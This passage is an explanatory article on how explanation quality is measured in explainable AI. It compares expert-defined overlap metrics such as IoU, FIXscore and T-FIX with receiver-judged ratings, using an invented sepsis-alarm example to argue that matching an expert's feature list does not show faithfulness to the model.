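# Expert-defined and receiver-judged measures of explanation quality in explainable AI

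## Who sets the standard in an explanation metric, and when

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. The demand is mostly for explanations of deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions of learned parameters that nobody can interpret as reasons. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand.

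The field has no agreed way to tell good explanations from bad ones. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluation, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Many researchers have judged explanations by eye. Nauta and colleagues looked at 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. About one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing, and one in five ran a study with users.

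A metric replaces a quick look at an explanation with a procedure that scores it against a standard. The standard may be the model itself, a specialist's list of relevant inputs, or the opinion of the person who has to use the explanation. Similar scores can mean different things if they come from different standards.

### Feature attribution and the people around it

Feature importance, or feature attribution, is the most common kind of explanation in the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. It gives each input feature a number, which can be positive or negative, for its influence on the model's output. A feature may be a column in a table, a patch of an image or a node in a graph.

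Such numbers can come from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the attribution of feature i as the average of f(z) − f(z without i), where f is the model's score and z ranges over the sets of features that include i, with every set size equally likely. For example, an invented loan model with two inputs, income and debt, has a score of 0.4 with both inputs switched off, 0.7 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.5 with both. Switching income on raises the score by 0.3 when debt is off and by 0.2 when debt is on, so income's attribution is 0.25. Switching debt on lowers the score by 0.1 when income is off and by 0.2 when income is on, so debt's attribution is −0.15. The two attributions sum to 0.10, the difference between the score with both inputs and the score with neither.

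LIME randomly switches the features of one input on and off and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to those outputs, counting samples more heavily the closer they are to the original input. The weights of this linear model are the attributions LIME reports.

Both methods are approximate, so their attributions can describe the model inaccurately. With many features, running every combination is infeasible, so SHAP implementations sample combinations, which adds noise. Both methods also need a stand-in for a "missing" feature, such as grey pixels in an image, and the choice of stand-in can change the result. With grey as the stand-in, a patch that is already grey gets an attribution of zero however much it matters.

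Judging an explanation can involve the model and up to three people or groups. The developer builds the model and usually picks the explanation method. A domain expert knows the subject of the task, such as medicine. The receiver, whom some papers call the "explainee" or "end user", gets the explanation and has to use it. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a physician who helps choose the inputs that matter and later works with the system is both expert and receiver. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, ask the makers of explanation methods to state their intended audience, from domain expert to layperson, and to separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the domain. Their example is a diagnosis, which needs one explanation for doctors and another for the patient's family.

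### Three standards

When the standard is the model, the evaluator tests whether the explanation shows what the model relied on. A typical test is to remove the features the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. When the standard comes from an expert, the evaluator checks whether the explanation picks out the inputs, regions or criteria the expert marked as relevant. When it comes from the receiver, the evaluator asks the receiver how good the explanation is. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) sorts existing measures in a similar way, but it puts all comparisons with a "ground truth" in one category, whether the truth comes from synthetic data or from human annotation.

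That category needs splitting, because the same formula can measure two different properties. One example is the overlap between the features in an explanation and a reference set. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which keeps an online catalogue of such metrics, separates the two properties by where the reference set came from. If the researcher generated the data so that only certain features determine the correct answer, the overlap can measure how faithful the explanation is to the model. If people marked the features, or the researcher reused existing annotations such as bounding boxes, it measures agreement with human expectations. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, this family of metrics has 119 references, more than any of the other 40 families, so the meaning of a large share of the field's scores depends on the origin of the reference set, which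 the formula does not specify.

Even with synthetic data, a model may reach high accuracy in an unintended way. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports the criticism that a fixed ground truth is insensitive to the actual model being explained. The reference set records what a model ought to use, but only a test on the model can show whether it does.

A receiver can also take part in an evaluation without setting its standard. In a simulation task, for instance, receivers see explanations and predict the model's output, and their predictions are scored against the actual output. A satisfaction rating has no such external check. Some metrics use none of the three standards, such as those that count the features in an explanation or time its computation. They measure brevity or speed, not the quality of the content.

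### Before or after

Comparing expert-defined with receiver-judged metrics varies both who sets the standard and when they set it. The expert lists criteria before anyone has seen the explanation, whereas the receiver rates it after seeing it. These two factors can vary independently, because an expert can also judge a finished explanation and a receiver can state requirements in advance.

*NEURON* (2026), which describes a system that explains clinical predictions in written narratives, uses an expert standard set beforehand. Its "clinical plausibility" metric compares the claims in a narrative with curated clinical thresholds, expected directions of risk and rules from guidelines. A claim that agrees with them scores 1.0, and a neutral mention scores 0.5. The evaluation also measures an "additivity gap", which is how far the attributions are from adding up as SHAP's should. *NEURON* rightly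 keeps the two scores separate, because a narrative could score well on plausibility even if the attributions beneath it don't add up.

For judgements made after the explanation exists, the clearest source is Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, who separate the goodness of an explanation from the satisfaction of its users. Goodness concerns properties on which the literature broadly agrees, such as clarity and precision. Independent researchers, who must not be the people who built the system, assess it with a checklist. Their job is to say whether the system's makers are right to claim that their explanations are good. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users report it on a questionnaire after they have worked with the system and received its explanations, with items on sufficient detail, apparent completeness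 and usefulness for their goals. (Whether the questionnaire measures what it should is a matter of its own validation.)

Hoffman and colleagues describe goodness as an "a priori" judgement and satisfaction as an "a posteriori" one. Both groups of judges see the explanation before rating it, but "a priori" here means that goodness is judged apart from any use, without a user's task or goals in view. They say the two instruments are very similar in content; the differences are in who fills them in and when. An explanation can pass the goodness checklist and still fail users in context because, in their view, what counts as an explanation depends on what a user already knows and wants to do. This view is close to pragmatic theories of explanation in philosophy.

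These independent judges are experts on explanations and need not know anything about medicine or credit. A checklist score from a computer scientist and a guideline score from a panel of physicians are both "expert" judgements, but they draw on different knowledge.

Measures that let receivers set the standard in advance are rarer. The nearest published case is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which measures how far two explanations of the same prediction differ. Two of its six metrics compare how the explanations rank a selected set of features, and an end user can supply that set. The user sets only part of the standard, because they choose which features to compare but not how an explanation should rank them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) removes that choice from one of these metrics by applying it to all features. A full version would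 record the receiver's beliefs first and then score the explanation against them. Sokol and Flach come close to this with coherence, which they define as consistency with the explainee's prior knowledge. They add that a system can achieve coherence only if it contains some model of what the explainee believes.

| Who supplies the standard | Before seeing the explanation | After seeing the explanation |
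|---|---|---|
| Expert | Curated thresholds and guideline rules for clinical narratives (*NEURON*) | Goodness checklist, filled in by independent researchers (Hoffman and colleagues) |
| Receiver | Features that an end user selects for comparing two explanations (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*) | Satisfaction questionnaire, filled in by users (Hoffman and colleagues) |

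If someone lists the good reasons for a prediction before seeing the explanation, the explanation cannot influence the list, and a program can apply the list to thousands of explanations. But the list omits any good reason its author did not think of. DFKI notes that models sometimes find valid reasons for a prediction that human annotators did not supply, and an overlap score counts these as errors.

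A judge who sees the explanation first can accept an unexpected reason, but can also be persuaded by a misleading one. Nauta and colleagues recount a warning about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels in an image that a model supposedly relied on. Some closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines independently of the model. An observer who sees a bird's outline highlighted, even an expert on birds, may mistake it for the model's reason for answering "bird".

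If an explanation scores low on an expert's list but receivers rate it highly, there are two possible reasons. Receivers may want something different from what the expert wants, or people in general, experts included, may judge an explanation more generously once they see it. Telling these apart requires ratings that experts give after seeing the explanation and requirements that receivers write down before seeing it.

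### Soundness, faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary, including the word "soundness", adds to the confusion. Kulesza and colleagues used the word in a 2013 study that varied the explanations a recommender system gave its users. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) glosses their "soundness" as nothing but the truth and their "completeness" as the whole truth, where "truth" means truth about the system. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says more plainly that a sound explanation is correct and a complete one identifies all the underlying causes.

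For Sokol and Flach, soundness measures "how truthful an explanation is with respect to the underlying predictive model". When the explanation is itself a small model, as with LIME, they suggest comparing its outputs with those of the original model, for example by rank correlation. A survey of health-care applications, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), treats soundness as one part of fidelity to the model and concludes that most of the proposed metrics for attributions can measure it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* shows LIME explanations for a photograph that a network labels electric guitar, acoustic guitar and Labrador, and warns that seeing that they look plausible does not evaluate their soundness.

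This usage is still current. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) defines a "soundness rate" for explanations of formal certificates, which are machine-checkable records that a system meets a specification. The evaluator reconstructs the certificate from the explanation and counts the explanation as sound only if the reconstruction contains no fact that was absent from the original. The explanation is again judged against the thing it explains, which here is a certificate rather than a prediction.

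No published metric seems to use "soundness" in its other possible sense, agreement with features that an expert chose in advance. The closest approach is in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which describes models for two cancers that use fewer than 100 features selected from thousands in health records. The selected features agree well with known risk factors, which gives clinicians confidence in the models. In the paper, however, this agreement is an added benefit and not part of what "sound" means. Calling a match with an expert's list "soundness" is a loose use of the term, and readers may take a high score as proof that the explanation is faithful to the model.

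"Faithfulness" is the more common word for that truth. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and they list a dozen or so rival or related terms, including fidelity, descriptive accuracy and transparency. Sokol and Flach exempt models that serve as their own explanation from any test of soundness, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how much it draws on each word, as explanations by design, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

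Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. They argue that people's judgements of an explanation can only measure plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need one. They say much the same of labels that humans provide in advance, because these carry assumptions about what the model *should* do. On their view, then, an expert's list and a receiver's rating both measure plausibility and give no evidence of faithfulness.

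The term "plausibility" is used for more than how convincing an explanation is. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, defines it as alignment with domain knowledge or ground truth, which an evaluator can check without asking whether anyone feels convinced. A patient may be unpersuaded by an explanation that follows the guidelines exactly, or persuaded by a fluent one that contradicts them. It is clearer to keep "plausibility" for convincingness and to call the match with what domain experts consider relevant "expert alignment".

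As part of expert alignment, *Evaluating Explainability* also requires clinical relevance, meaning that the explanation must address the critical part of the task. If the task is to assess breast density, the explanation should concentrate on the dense tissue in the mammogram. An explanation that highlights peripheral areas might seem plausible in some contexts but still be useless for this assessment. Experts therefore need to know the task before they mark features as relevant.

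### A sepsis alarm

An invented example makes it possible to hold these standards side by side. A hospital runs an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model behind it takes five inputs for each patient:

- temperature
- heart rate
- lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen
- ward code, the label of the ward where the patient lies
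- time of the blood test

Suppose that, before anyone has seen an explanation, a sepsis specialist selects temperature, heart rate and lactate as the inputs that should matter. Suppose also that the model relies on lactate and ward code, which nobody in a real hospital would know without testing it. The model may have learned to use ward code because some wards had many more sepsis cases than others in the training data.

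The alarm goes off for a patient, and two methods each produce an explanation. Explanation A lists temperature, heart rate and lactate, and Explanation B lists lactate and ward code.

Explanation A matches the specialist's list exactly, so it has the highest possible expert alignment. But it describes the model poorly, because it names two inputs that the model does not use and omits one that it does. Explanation B describes the model correctly, but it lacks two of the specialist's features and includes one that the specialist did not choose. A doctor who sees only explanation B would find the ward code odd, but could not tell whether the model wrongly relies on it or the explanation method has made a mistake.

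The receiver is the nurse who answers the alarm. Someone has to collect her ratings of A and B, because neither the specialist's list nor the facts about the model determine what she will think of them. She may find A more reassuring because it sounds medical, or she may prefer B because she has long suspected that the alarm goes off too often on her ward.

The specialist's view could also depend on when they are asked. If they saw explanation B first, they might accept the ward code as a rough sign of how ill the patients on a ward are, or they might reject it as a shortcut that will fail as soon as the hospital rearranges its beds. The earlier list of three features doesn't include ward code, so it captures neither reaction.

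## How scores based on expert-selected features are computed

The simplest way to turn the sepsis specialist's list into a score is to count the features it shares with an explanation. If E is the set of features that the explanation names and S is the set that the expert selected, three ratios are in common use:

- Precision is |E ∩ S| / |E|, the share of the explanation's features that the expert also selected.
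- Recall is |E ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the expert's features that the explanation names.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S|, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

Explanation A matches the specialist's list, so its precision, recall and IoU are all 1. Explanation B lists lactate and ward code, but the specialist selected only lactate, so its precision is 1/2. It includes one of the specialist's three features, so its recall is 1/3. The two sets share one feature out of four, so its IoU is 1/4. These formulas don't take the model into account, so describing it correctly doesn't raise B's scores.

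Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone. An explanation that lists only lactate has a precision of 1 and an IoU of 1/3, while one that lists all five inputs has a recall of 1 and an IoU of 3/5. The second explanation does not distinguish between the inputs, and its IoU is 3/5 only because the specialist selected three of the five. An overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the input the expert selected.

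### Cutoffs and levels of importance

The three ratios treat a feature as either named or not, whereas a method such as SHAP gives every input a number. The evaluator therefore has to choose a cutoff, for example by keeping the k features with the largest attributions. Suppose a method gives lactate 0.30, ward code 0.25, temperature 0.04, heart rate 0.01 and the time of the blood test 0. The scores then depend on k:

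| k | Features kept | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lactate | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | + ward code | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | + temperature | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | + heart rate | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | + time of blood test | 3/5 | 1 | 3/5 |

The attributions are the same in every row, yet IoU triples between k = 2 and k = 4. The two features that raise it have almost no influence on the model's output.

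In *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi use expert-assigned levels of importance instead of a single cutoff. Their data came from a company that builds machines for making tissue paper. Production experts and data analysts agreed on whether each feature, such as the number of paper layers or the hardness of a rubber roll, should have low, medium or high importance for predicting the paper's bulk or resistance. The evaluator then ranks the features by attribution and assigns as many to each level as the experts did. For example, if the experts rated four of ten features as high, the top four in the ranking count as high. The score is the share of features whose level matches the experts'.

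Suppose the sepsis specialist had rated lactate high, temperature and heart rate medium, and the other two inputs low. The table ranks lactate first, which matches. Ward code and temperature come next and count as medium, so only temperature matches. Heart rate and the time of the blood test count as low, so only the time matches. The score is 3/5. The ward code's high rank causes both mismatches, because it also pushes heart rate down a level.

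Alfeo and colleagues used this score to compare SHAP with their own method, which counts how often the value of a single feature is enough to change the prediction for cases near the model's decision boundary. Their method agreed with the experts better than SHAP did on resistance and on two of the three classes of bulk. They treat the experts' levels as a ground truth for checking whether a method over- or underestimates a feature. This assumes that the model weighs the features as the experts do.

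### FIXscore

Experts can assess the inputs in a short table one by one, but an image has thousands of pixels, and experts don't have a view on each. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores groups of inputs, such as a region of an image or a set of words. FIX stands for "features interpretable to experts". The benchmark has six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine, and its metric, FIXscore, measures how well a collection of groups matches the units experts think in.

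The computation has three steps:

1. ExpertAlign gives each group a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fits expert knowledge.
2. FeatureAlign gives each input feature the average ExpertAlign of all the groups that contain it. A feature that lies in no group gets 0.
3. FIXscore is the average of FeatureAlign over all the input features.

For an input x with d features and a collection of groups Ĝ, FIXscore(Ĝ, x) = (1/d) Σ FeatureAlign(i, Ĝ, x), where the sum runs over the features i from 1 to d. As Jin and colleagues intended, averaging over features means that repeating the groups of a perfect collection does not raise its score, and that adding an expert feature always raises the score if it covers features of x that no other group covers.

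The calculation of ExpertAlign depends on what the experts have supplied. In the "explicit" case, they have annotated the relevant groups of features, and ExpertAlign is the IoU between an extracted group and the expert group it matches best. For the sepsis alarm, each explanation can serve as one extracted group and the specialist's three features as the only expert group. Explanation A has an IoU of 1, so temperature, heart rate and lactate each get 1. Ward code and the time of the blood test are not in the extracted group, so they get 0. A's FIXscore is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. Explanation B has an IoU of 1/4, so lactate and ward code each get 0.25 and its FIXscore is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1.

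A matches the expert exactly but scores only 0.6, because inputs outside every expert group still count in the denominator. Jin and colleagues' proof that the experts' own groups score 1 assumes that these groups together cover every input. That assumption is reasonable if experts divide up the whole input, but the sepsis specialist left out two inputs on purpose.

When the expert groups cover only some of the inputs, an explanation can also raise its score by including a group of all the inputs. A single group of all five inputs has an IoU of 3/5 with the specialist's group, so every input gets 0.6 and the FIXscore is 0.6, the same as for the exact match. Adding this group to the exact match raises the FIXscore to 0.72, because temperature, heart rate and lactate each get 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6, while the other two inputs get 0.6.

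Something similar happens in the benchmark's own results. Jin and colleagues tried nine ways of forming groups on images of gallbladder surgery in which surgeons had annotated the organs. A baseline that puts every pixel into one group scored highest, at 0.46. The best of the others, a large segmentation model called SAM, scored 0.36. The IoU between the whole image and one region is the share of the image that the region fills, so the 0.46 means that the largest annotated region fills a little under half of the image on average. On chest X-rays, where the expert features are 14 smaller structures such as the heart and left lung, the same baseline scored 0.22 and the best method scored 0.34.

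Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. This may well be true, but a low score is hard to interpret because even a perfect match can score below 1. The chest X-ray results have the further weakness that no radiologist marked the images for the benchmark. The researchers could not find a dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so they had a pre-trained model draw the outlines. The standard draws on expert knowledge only in that experts refer to anatomical structures in their reports.

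### When experts write a rule instead of marking features

Annotation is expensive, so FIXscore also has an "implicit" case, in which an expert specifies a function that scores any group. Four of the six datasets use one. In the cosmology task, a model takes a map of how matter is spread through a simulated universe and predicts two physical parameters. Cosmologists think about such maps in terms of voids, which hold less matter than average, and clusters, which hold much more. The function multiplies the share of a group's pixels that belong to a void or a cluster by a measure of purity, meaning how close those pixels are to being all void or all cluster.

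Purity is (2 − H) / 2, where H is the entropy of the void and cluster pixels, a measure that runs from 0 for a group with only one kind to 1 for an even mixture. A group of 100 pixels with 80 in voids and 20 in neither has a share of 0.8 and a purity of 1, so it scores 0.8. If 40 of those 80 pixels belong to clusters instead, purity falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.4. (Jin and colleagues write that purity falls to 0 for an even mixture, but the formula they print gives 0.5.)

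An expert can write such a rule without seeing each example, but the rule may separate good groups from bad ones only weakly. On the cosmology maps, random groups of pixels scored 0.55 and the best method scored 0.56. The baseline that puts the whole map into one group scored almost as high, which is possible only if void and cluster pixels make up more than half of the average map, so almost any group will contain many of them. On the politeness task, where the rule compares words with categories such as gratitude and apology, random groups scored 0.65 and the best method scored 0.69.

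Using a rule instead of a list can also change an explanation's score. Suppose the sepsis specialist writes a rule that scores a group by the share of its inputs that measure the patient's body. Explanation A still gets 0.6. Half of explanation B's inputs qualify, so lactate and ward code each get 0.5 and its FIXscore is 0.2, twice what it was with the annotated list. B scores higher because the rule, unlike IoU, does not penalize it for omitting temperature and heart rate. This is one reason FIXscores from different tasks are not comparable, as Jin and colleagues point out.

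### T-FIX, a version for explanations in prose

Language models explain their answers in sentences, which have no fixed features to compare with an expert's selection. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a successor to FIX with many of the same authors, replaces the marked features with written criteria, each stating one piece of knowledge that experts use in a task. One of the nine criteria for sepsis is that a lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L in the first two hours indicates poor blood supply to the tissues and a higher risk of death. Another requires at least two signs of SIRS, a body-wide inflammatory response, such as a temperature above 38 °C and a heart rate above 90.

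One criterion is that staff gave antibiotics or drew blood cultures within two hours. This describes the staff's actions rather than the patient's body, and it shows that they already suspected a serious infection. Havaldar and colleagues also used blood cultures and antibiotics in their rule for labelling patients as high-risk, so an explanation can earn credit for citing part of the label's definition.

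To save the experts' time, the researchers had a language model, OpenAI's o3 with its "deep research" tool, review the literature and draft each list of criteria. Ten experts, five from medicine, three from cosmology and two from psychology, then removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and refined the result. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, since they rested on published work, but people editing a list may also accept items they would never have written themselves. The study has no lists that experts wrote from scratch for comparison.

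Once the criteria exist, a second language model scores each explanation without further help from the experts. In the main experiments this evaluator was GPT-5-mini. It works in four stages:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merges claims that repeat the same evidence in different words.
2. It removes claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass.
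3. For each criterion, it collects all the related claims and labels them as a group. "Complete" is worth 1, "partial" 0.5 and "none" 0.
4. Each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the T-FIX score is the average over all claims. Removed claims and claims that fit no criterion count as 0.

Suppose a language model explains the sepsis alarm with four claims:

| Claim | Evaluator's finding | Score |
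|---|---|---|
| Lactate is 4 mmol/L, so the tissues may lack oxygen | Complete match with the lactate criterion | 1 |
| The heart rate of 110 suggests inflammation | Partial match with the SIRS criterion, which needs a second sign | 0.5 |
| The ward code points to a higher risk | None: no criterion mentions wards | 0 |
| The patient is confused | Ungrounded: the inputs do not record the patient's mental state | 0 |

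The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. Confusion is one of the signs in the experts' criteria, so the last claim might have earned credit if the record had supported it. The filter is meant to prevent invented evidence from earning credit for sounding expert.

If the explanation also said that the temperature was 39 °C, the evaluator would group that claim with the heart rate. Together they satisfy the SIRS criterion, so both score 1 and the total becomes 3/5. Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping stage after their experts objected to an early version that judged each claim alone. The experts objected because clinical criteria often need several findings together.

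Taking the highest score, where FIXscore takes an average, prevents loose associations from lowering a claim's score. For example, a raised heart rate is strong evidence of SIRS but only loosely related to the shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure), so an average would lower the score of a claim that cites it. Havaldar and colleagues show that the maximum is the only rule with four properties: a complete match always earns 1, a further match that is no better never lowers the score, a single match keeps its own score, and no combination exceeds the best match. This follows because a claim's best match alone earns its own score, adding weaker matches cannot lower that score, and the combined score cannot exceed it.

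Averaging over claims also makes the T-FIX score similar to precision, with no counterpart to recall. An explanation containing only the lactate claim would score 1 despite omitting eight of the nine criteria. Dropping the last two claims from the example would double its score to 0.75. FIXscore averages over the inputs instead, so an explanation loses credit for any inputs it leaves uncovered. This difference matters less within the T-FIX experiments, where most prompts asked for three to five sentences, than it would when comparing long explanations with short ones.

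### How well the pipeline has been checked

Havaldar and colleagues checked the pipeline on 35 examples, five from each of seven tasks, which contained 295 claims. Two of six annotators judged each example, rating each output of the pipeline as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). The annotators were PhD students in machine learning who co-authored the paper, and the domain experts had taught them how to judge the explanations. The average rating was 0.94 for extracting claims, 0.87 for filtering and grouping them, and 0.92 for labelling their alignment.

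Agreement between the annotators was less impressive. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree, was 0.72 for extraction but about 0.40 for each of the other stages. Kappa tends to be low when most ratings fall into one category, as they did here, so the annotators may not have disagreed often, but they differed considerably about which outputs were wrong. They also saw the pipeline's label before judging it, and approving a plausible label is easier than producing one independently.

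In a separate check, the domain experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and discussed the labels in interviews. Havaldar and colleagues report that the experts largely agreed with the pipeline, but give no rate of agreement. In one disagreement, the evaluator gave full credit to the claim that a decline in brightness across all wavelengths supports a Type Ia supernova, whereas the experts wanted to give half credit because many short-lived events fade in that way. In another, from the politeness task, the evaluator treated "we" as a sign of solidarity in a sentence where the word referred to an institution.

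The evaluator labelled the claim that advanced age is a risk factor as partial because it omitted the threshold of 65 years. In the sepsis interview, the experts accepted this label but said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than a scoring system with fixed thresholds. The sepsis criteria could therefore miss some of how the physicians who approved them reason, even if the pipeline applied them perfectly.

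As a further check, Havaldar and colleagues had two other language models score the same explanations on three of the tasks, and they describe the rankings as largely consistent. This seems too generous for gallbladder surgery, where GPT-5.2's explanations ranked last of six with GPT-5-mini as the evaluator, second with a Gemini model and first with a Qwen model. The scores themselves also changed. On the cosmology maps, Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations scored 0.74 with one evaluator and 0.45 with another. An expert-alignment score from this pipeline therefore depends on the evaluator as well as on the experts.

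### Scores by domain

The main experiment used 100 examples from each of seven tasks and six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as they stood in January 2026. Each model explained its answers under four styles of prompt: a plain request for an explanation, step-by-step reasoning, self-questioning, and division into subquestions. The table shows each task's lowest and highest average scores across all models and prompts, along with the number of criteria and the annotators' agreement from the validation.

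| Task | Expert criteria | Lowest and highest T-FIX score | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmology maps | 6 | 0.63–0.91 | 0.41 |
| Supernovae | 7 | 0.54–0.89 | 0.49 |
| Politeness | 19 | 0.64–0.90 | 0.66 |
| Emotion | 18 | 0.66–0.92 | 0.62 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 9 | 0.51–0.77 | 0.44 |
| Cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.22–0.68 | 0.48 |
| Sepsis | 9 | 0.30–0.56 | 0.35 |

No model led on every task. The two Gemini models had the highest scores on sepsis and the lowest on cardiac arrest. The more elaborate prompts raised some scores and lowered others. Scores were lowest in medicine, and Havaldar and colleagues infer that clinical reasoning is harder for language models because it combines many findings and affects patients' safety.

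The criteria could explain part of the gap. A single "thank you" satisfies the politeness criterion on gratitude, whereas a claim about sepsis may need both a number above a threshold and a second finding. Reasoning of the same quality could therefore score lower under the sepsis criteria. FIXscores are not comparable across tasks because each task has its own alignment function. T-FIX uses the same formula for every task but different criteria, so its scores have a milder form of this problem. It is safer to compare two models' scores on sepsis than to compare scores on sepsis with scores on politeness.

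Havaldar and colleagues also tested whether models that answer correctly give more expert-aligned explanations. They computed the correlation between T-FIX score and accuracy for each task and prompt style, and nearly all the correlations were weak or not statistically significant. On the supernova task, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 with a plain prompt chose the right class of object out of 14 in about 8% of cases, close to chance, but its explanations still scored 0.78. A claim that a light curve rises fast and fades slowly can match a criterion even if the model then misclassifies the object.

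These results suggest that expert alignment and accuracy have no consistent correlation of at least moderate size. This is a weaker claim than Havaldar and colleagues' conclusion that the two are largely independent. They calculate that a test with 100 examples has an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Even so, a high T-FIX score clearly does not indicate that the answer is right.

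In a separate analysis, the researchers used entropy again to measure how evenly each task's claims were spread over the criteria. Claims were spread more evenly in the high-scoring politeness and emotion tasks than in gallbladder surgery and cardiac arrest, where the models kept returning to a few criteria. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that well-aligned explanations may need a wider range of expert knowledge, though they add that this is only a correlation. The politeness and emotion tasks also have about twice as many criteria as the medical ones, which by itself allows a higher entropy.

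### The case for asking experts in advance

The strongest practical reason for fixing criteria beforehand is that many more explanations can be scored. Havaldar and colleagues contrast their method with a study by Kutbi and colleagues, in which seven physicians annotated 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses, and with one by Hyk and colleagues that took four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers. Six models, four prompt styles and 700 examples make 16,800 explanations, more than any panel of surgeons would read. The language models in the T-FIX experiments cost about $1,500 in total.

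The nine sepsis criteria apply to any explanation of a sepsis prediction, including one from a model built after the experts approved them. A developer can therefore score each new version of a system against the same standard. Some large medical benchmarks, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, instead have a separate set of criteria for each example, and these don't apply to examples outside the benchmark. Experts who disagree with the sepsis criteria can replace them with their own.

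Efforts to save expert time can remove too much expert input. Havaldar and colleagues recommend that anyone adding a new domain have a language model draft the criteria, and they describe expert review as optional. Without that review, one language model writes the criteria and another applies them, so the score measures agreement with a machine's summary of the literature.

They also argue that the people who receive explanations in surgery, astronomy or therapy are often experts themselves, who want reasoning they can check against the accepted principles of their field. Jin and colleagues make a similar point about surgeons, who discuss safety in terms of organs and anatomical landmarks and get little from a map of important pixels. An expert standard is then a reasonable guess at what the receiver needs, but it remains untested. Havaldar and colleagues leave to future work the question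 of how expert-aligned explanations affect practitioners' decisions.

The argument also applies only to receivers who share the expert's knowledge and task, which would include the sepsis specialist and perhaps a doctor on the same ward. It would not cover the nurse who answers the alarm, because she has a different task, deciding within minutes whether to call that doctor, and nobody asked her which features would help.

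## What happens when the model does not use the expert's features

If the sepsis specialist answers the alarm instead of the nurse, the receiver has the expert's knowledge and task, so an explanation that matches the expert's list contains the reasons this receiver looks for. The list can still be a poor test of the explanation, because the specialist wrote it without looking at the model.

Explanation A has an IoU of 1 with the specialist's list and explanation B has an IoU of 1/4, but only B correctly describes the hospital's model, which relies on lactate and ward code. An evaluator who picked the explanation with the higher IoU would choose A, which is false.

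Now imagine a second hospital, whose model does rely on temperature, heart rate and lactate. The same two explanations appear there:

| The model relies on | Explanation | IoU with the specialist's list | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, heart rate, lactate | A | 1 | Yes |
| Temperature, heart rate, lactate | B | 1/4 | No |
| Lactate, ward code | A | 1 | No |
| Lactate, ward code | B | 1/4 | Yes |

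The scores are the same in both hospitals, although the last column reverses. The reasoning behind this table applies to any score that compares an explanation with a fixed selection:

1. The expert makes the selection without looking at the model.
2. The score depends only on the selection and the explanation, so replacing the model while keeping both of these the same cannot change the score.
3. Replacing the model can change whether the explanation is faithful.

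The score therefore does not measure faithfulness. A low score may occur because the explanation is wrong about a model that uses the expert's features, or because it correctly shows that the model does not use them. A better formula would not distinguish these cases, because precision, recall and FIXscore have the same inputs as IoU.

The specialist may still be right about sepsis, and the score can still be useful. A low score counts against the explanation if the model is known to use the specialist's features, and against the model if the explanation is known to be faithful. The score is hard to interpret when neither is known, which is usually the case when someone needs an explanation.

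### Other versions of the argument

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, object that such metrics rely on prior knowledge that is independent of the model. Models often use cues that no person would list, such as textures or changes to an image that are too small to see. When a model happens to use the cues people expect, a faithful explanation scores high and, according to Wang and Wang, an unfaithful one scores low, so the flaw is easy to overlook. When the model uses other cues, a faithful explanation scores low and the score of an unfaithful one is uncertain.

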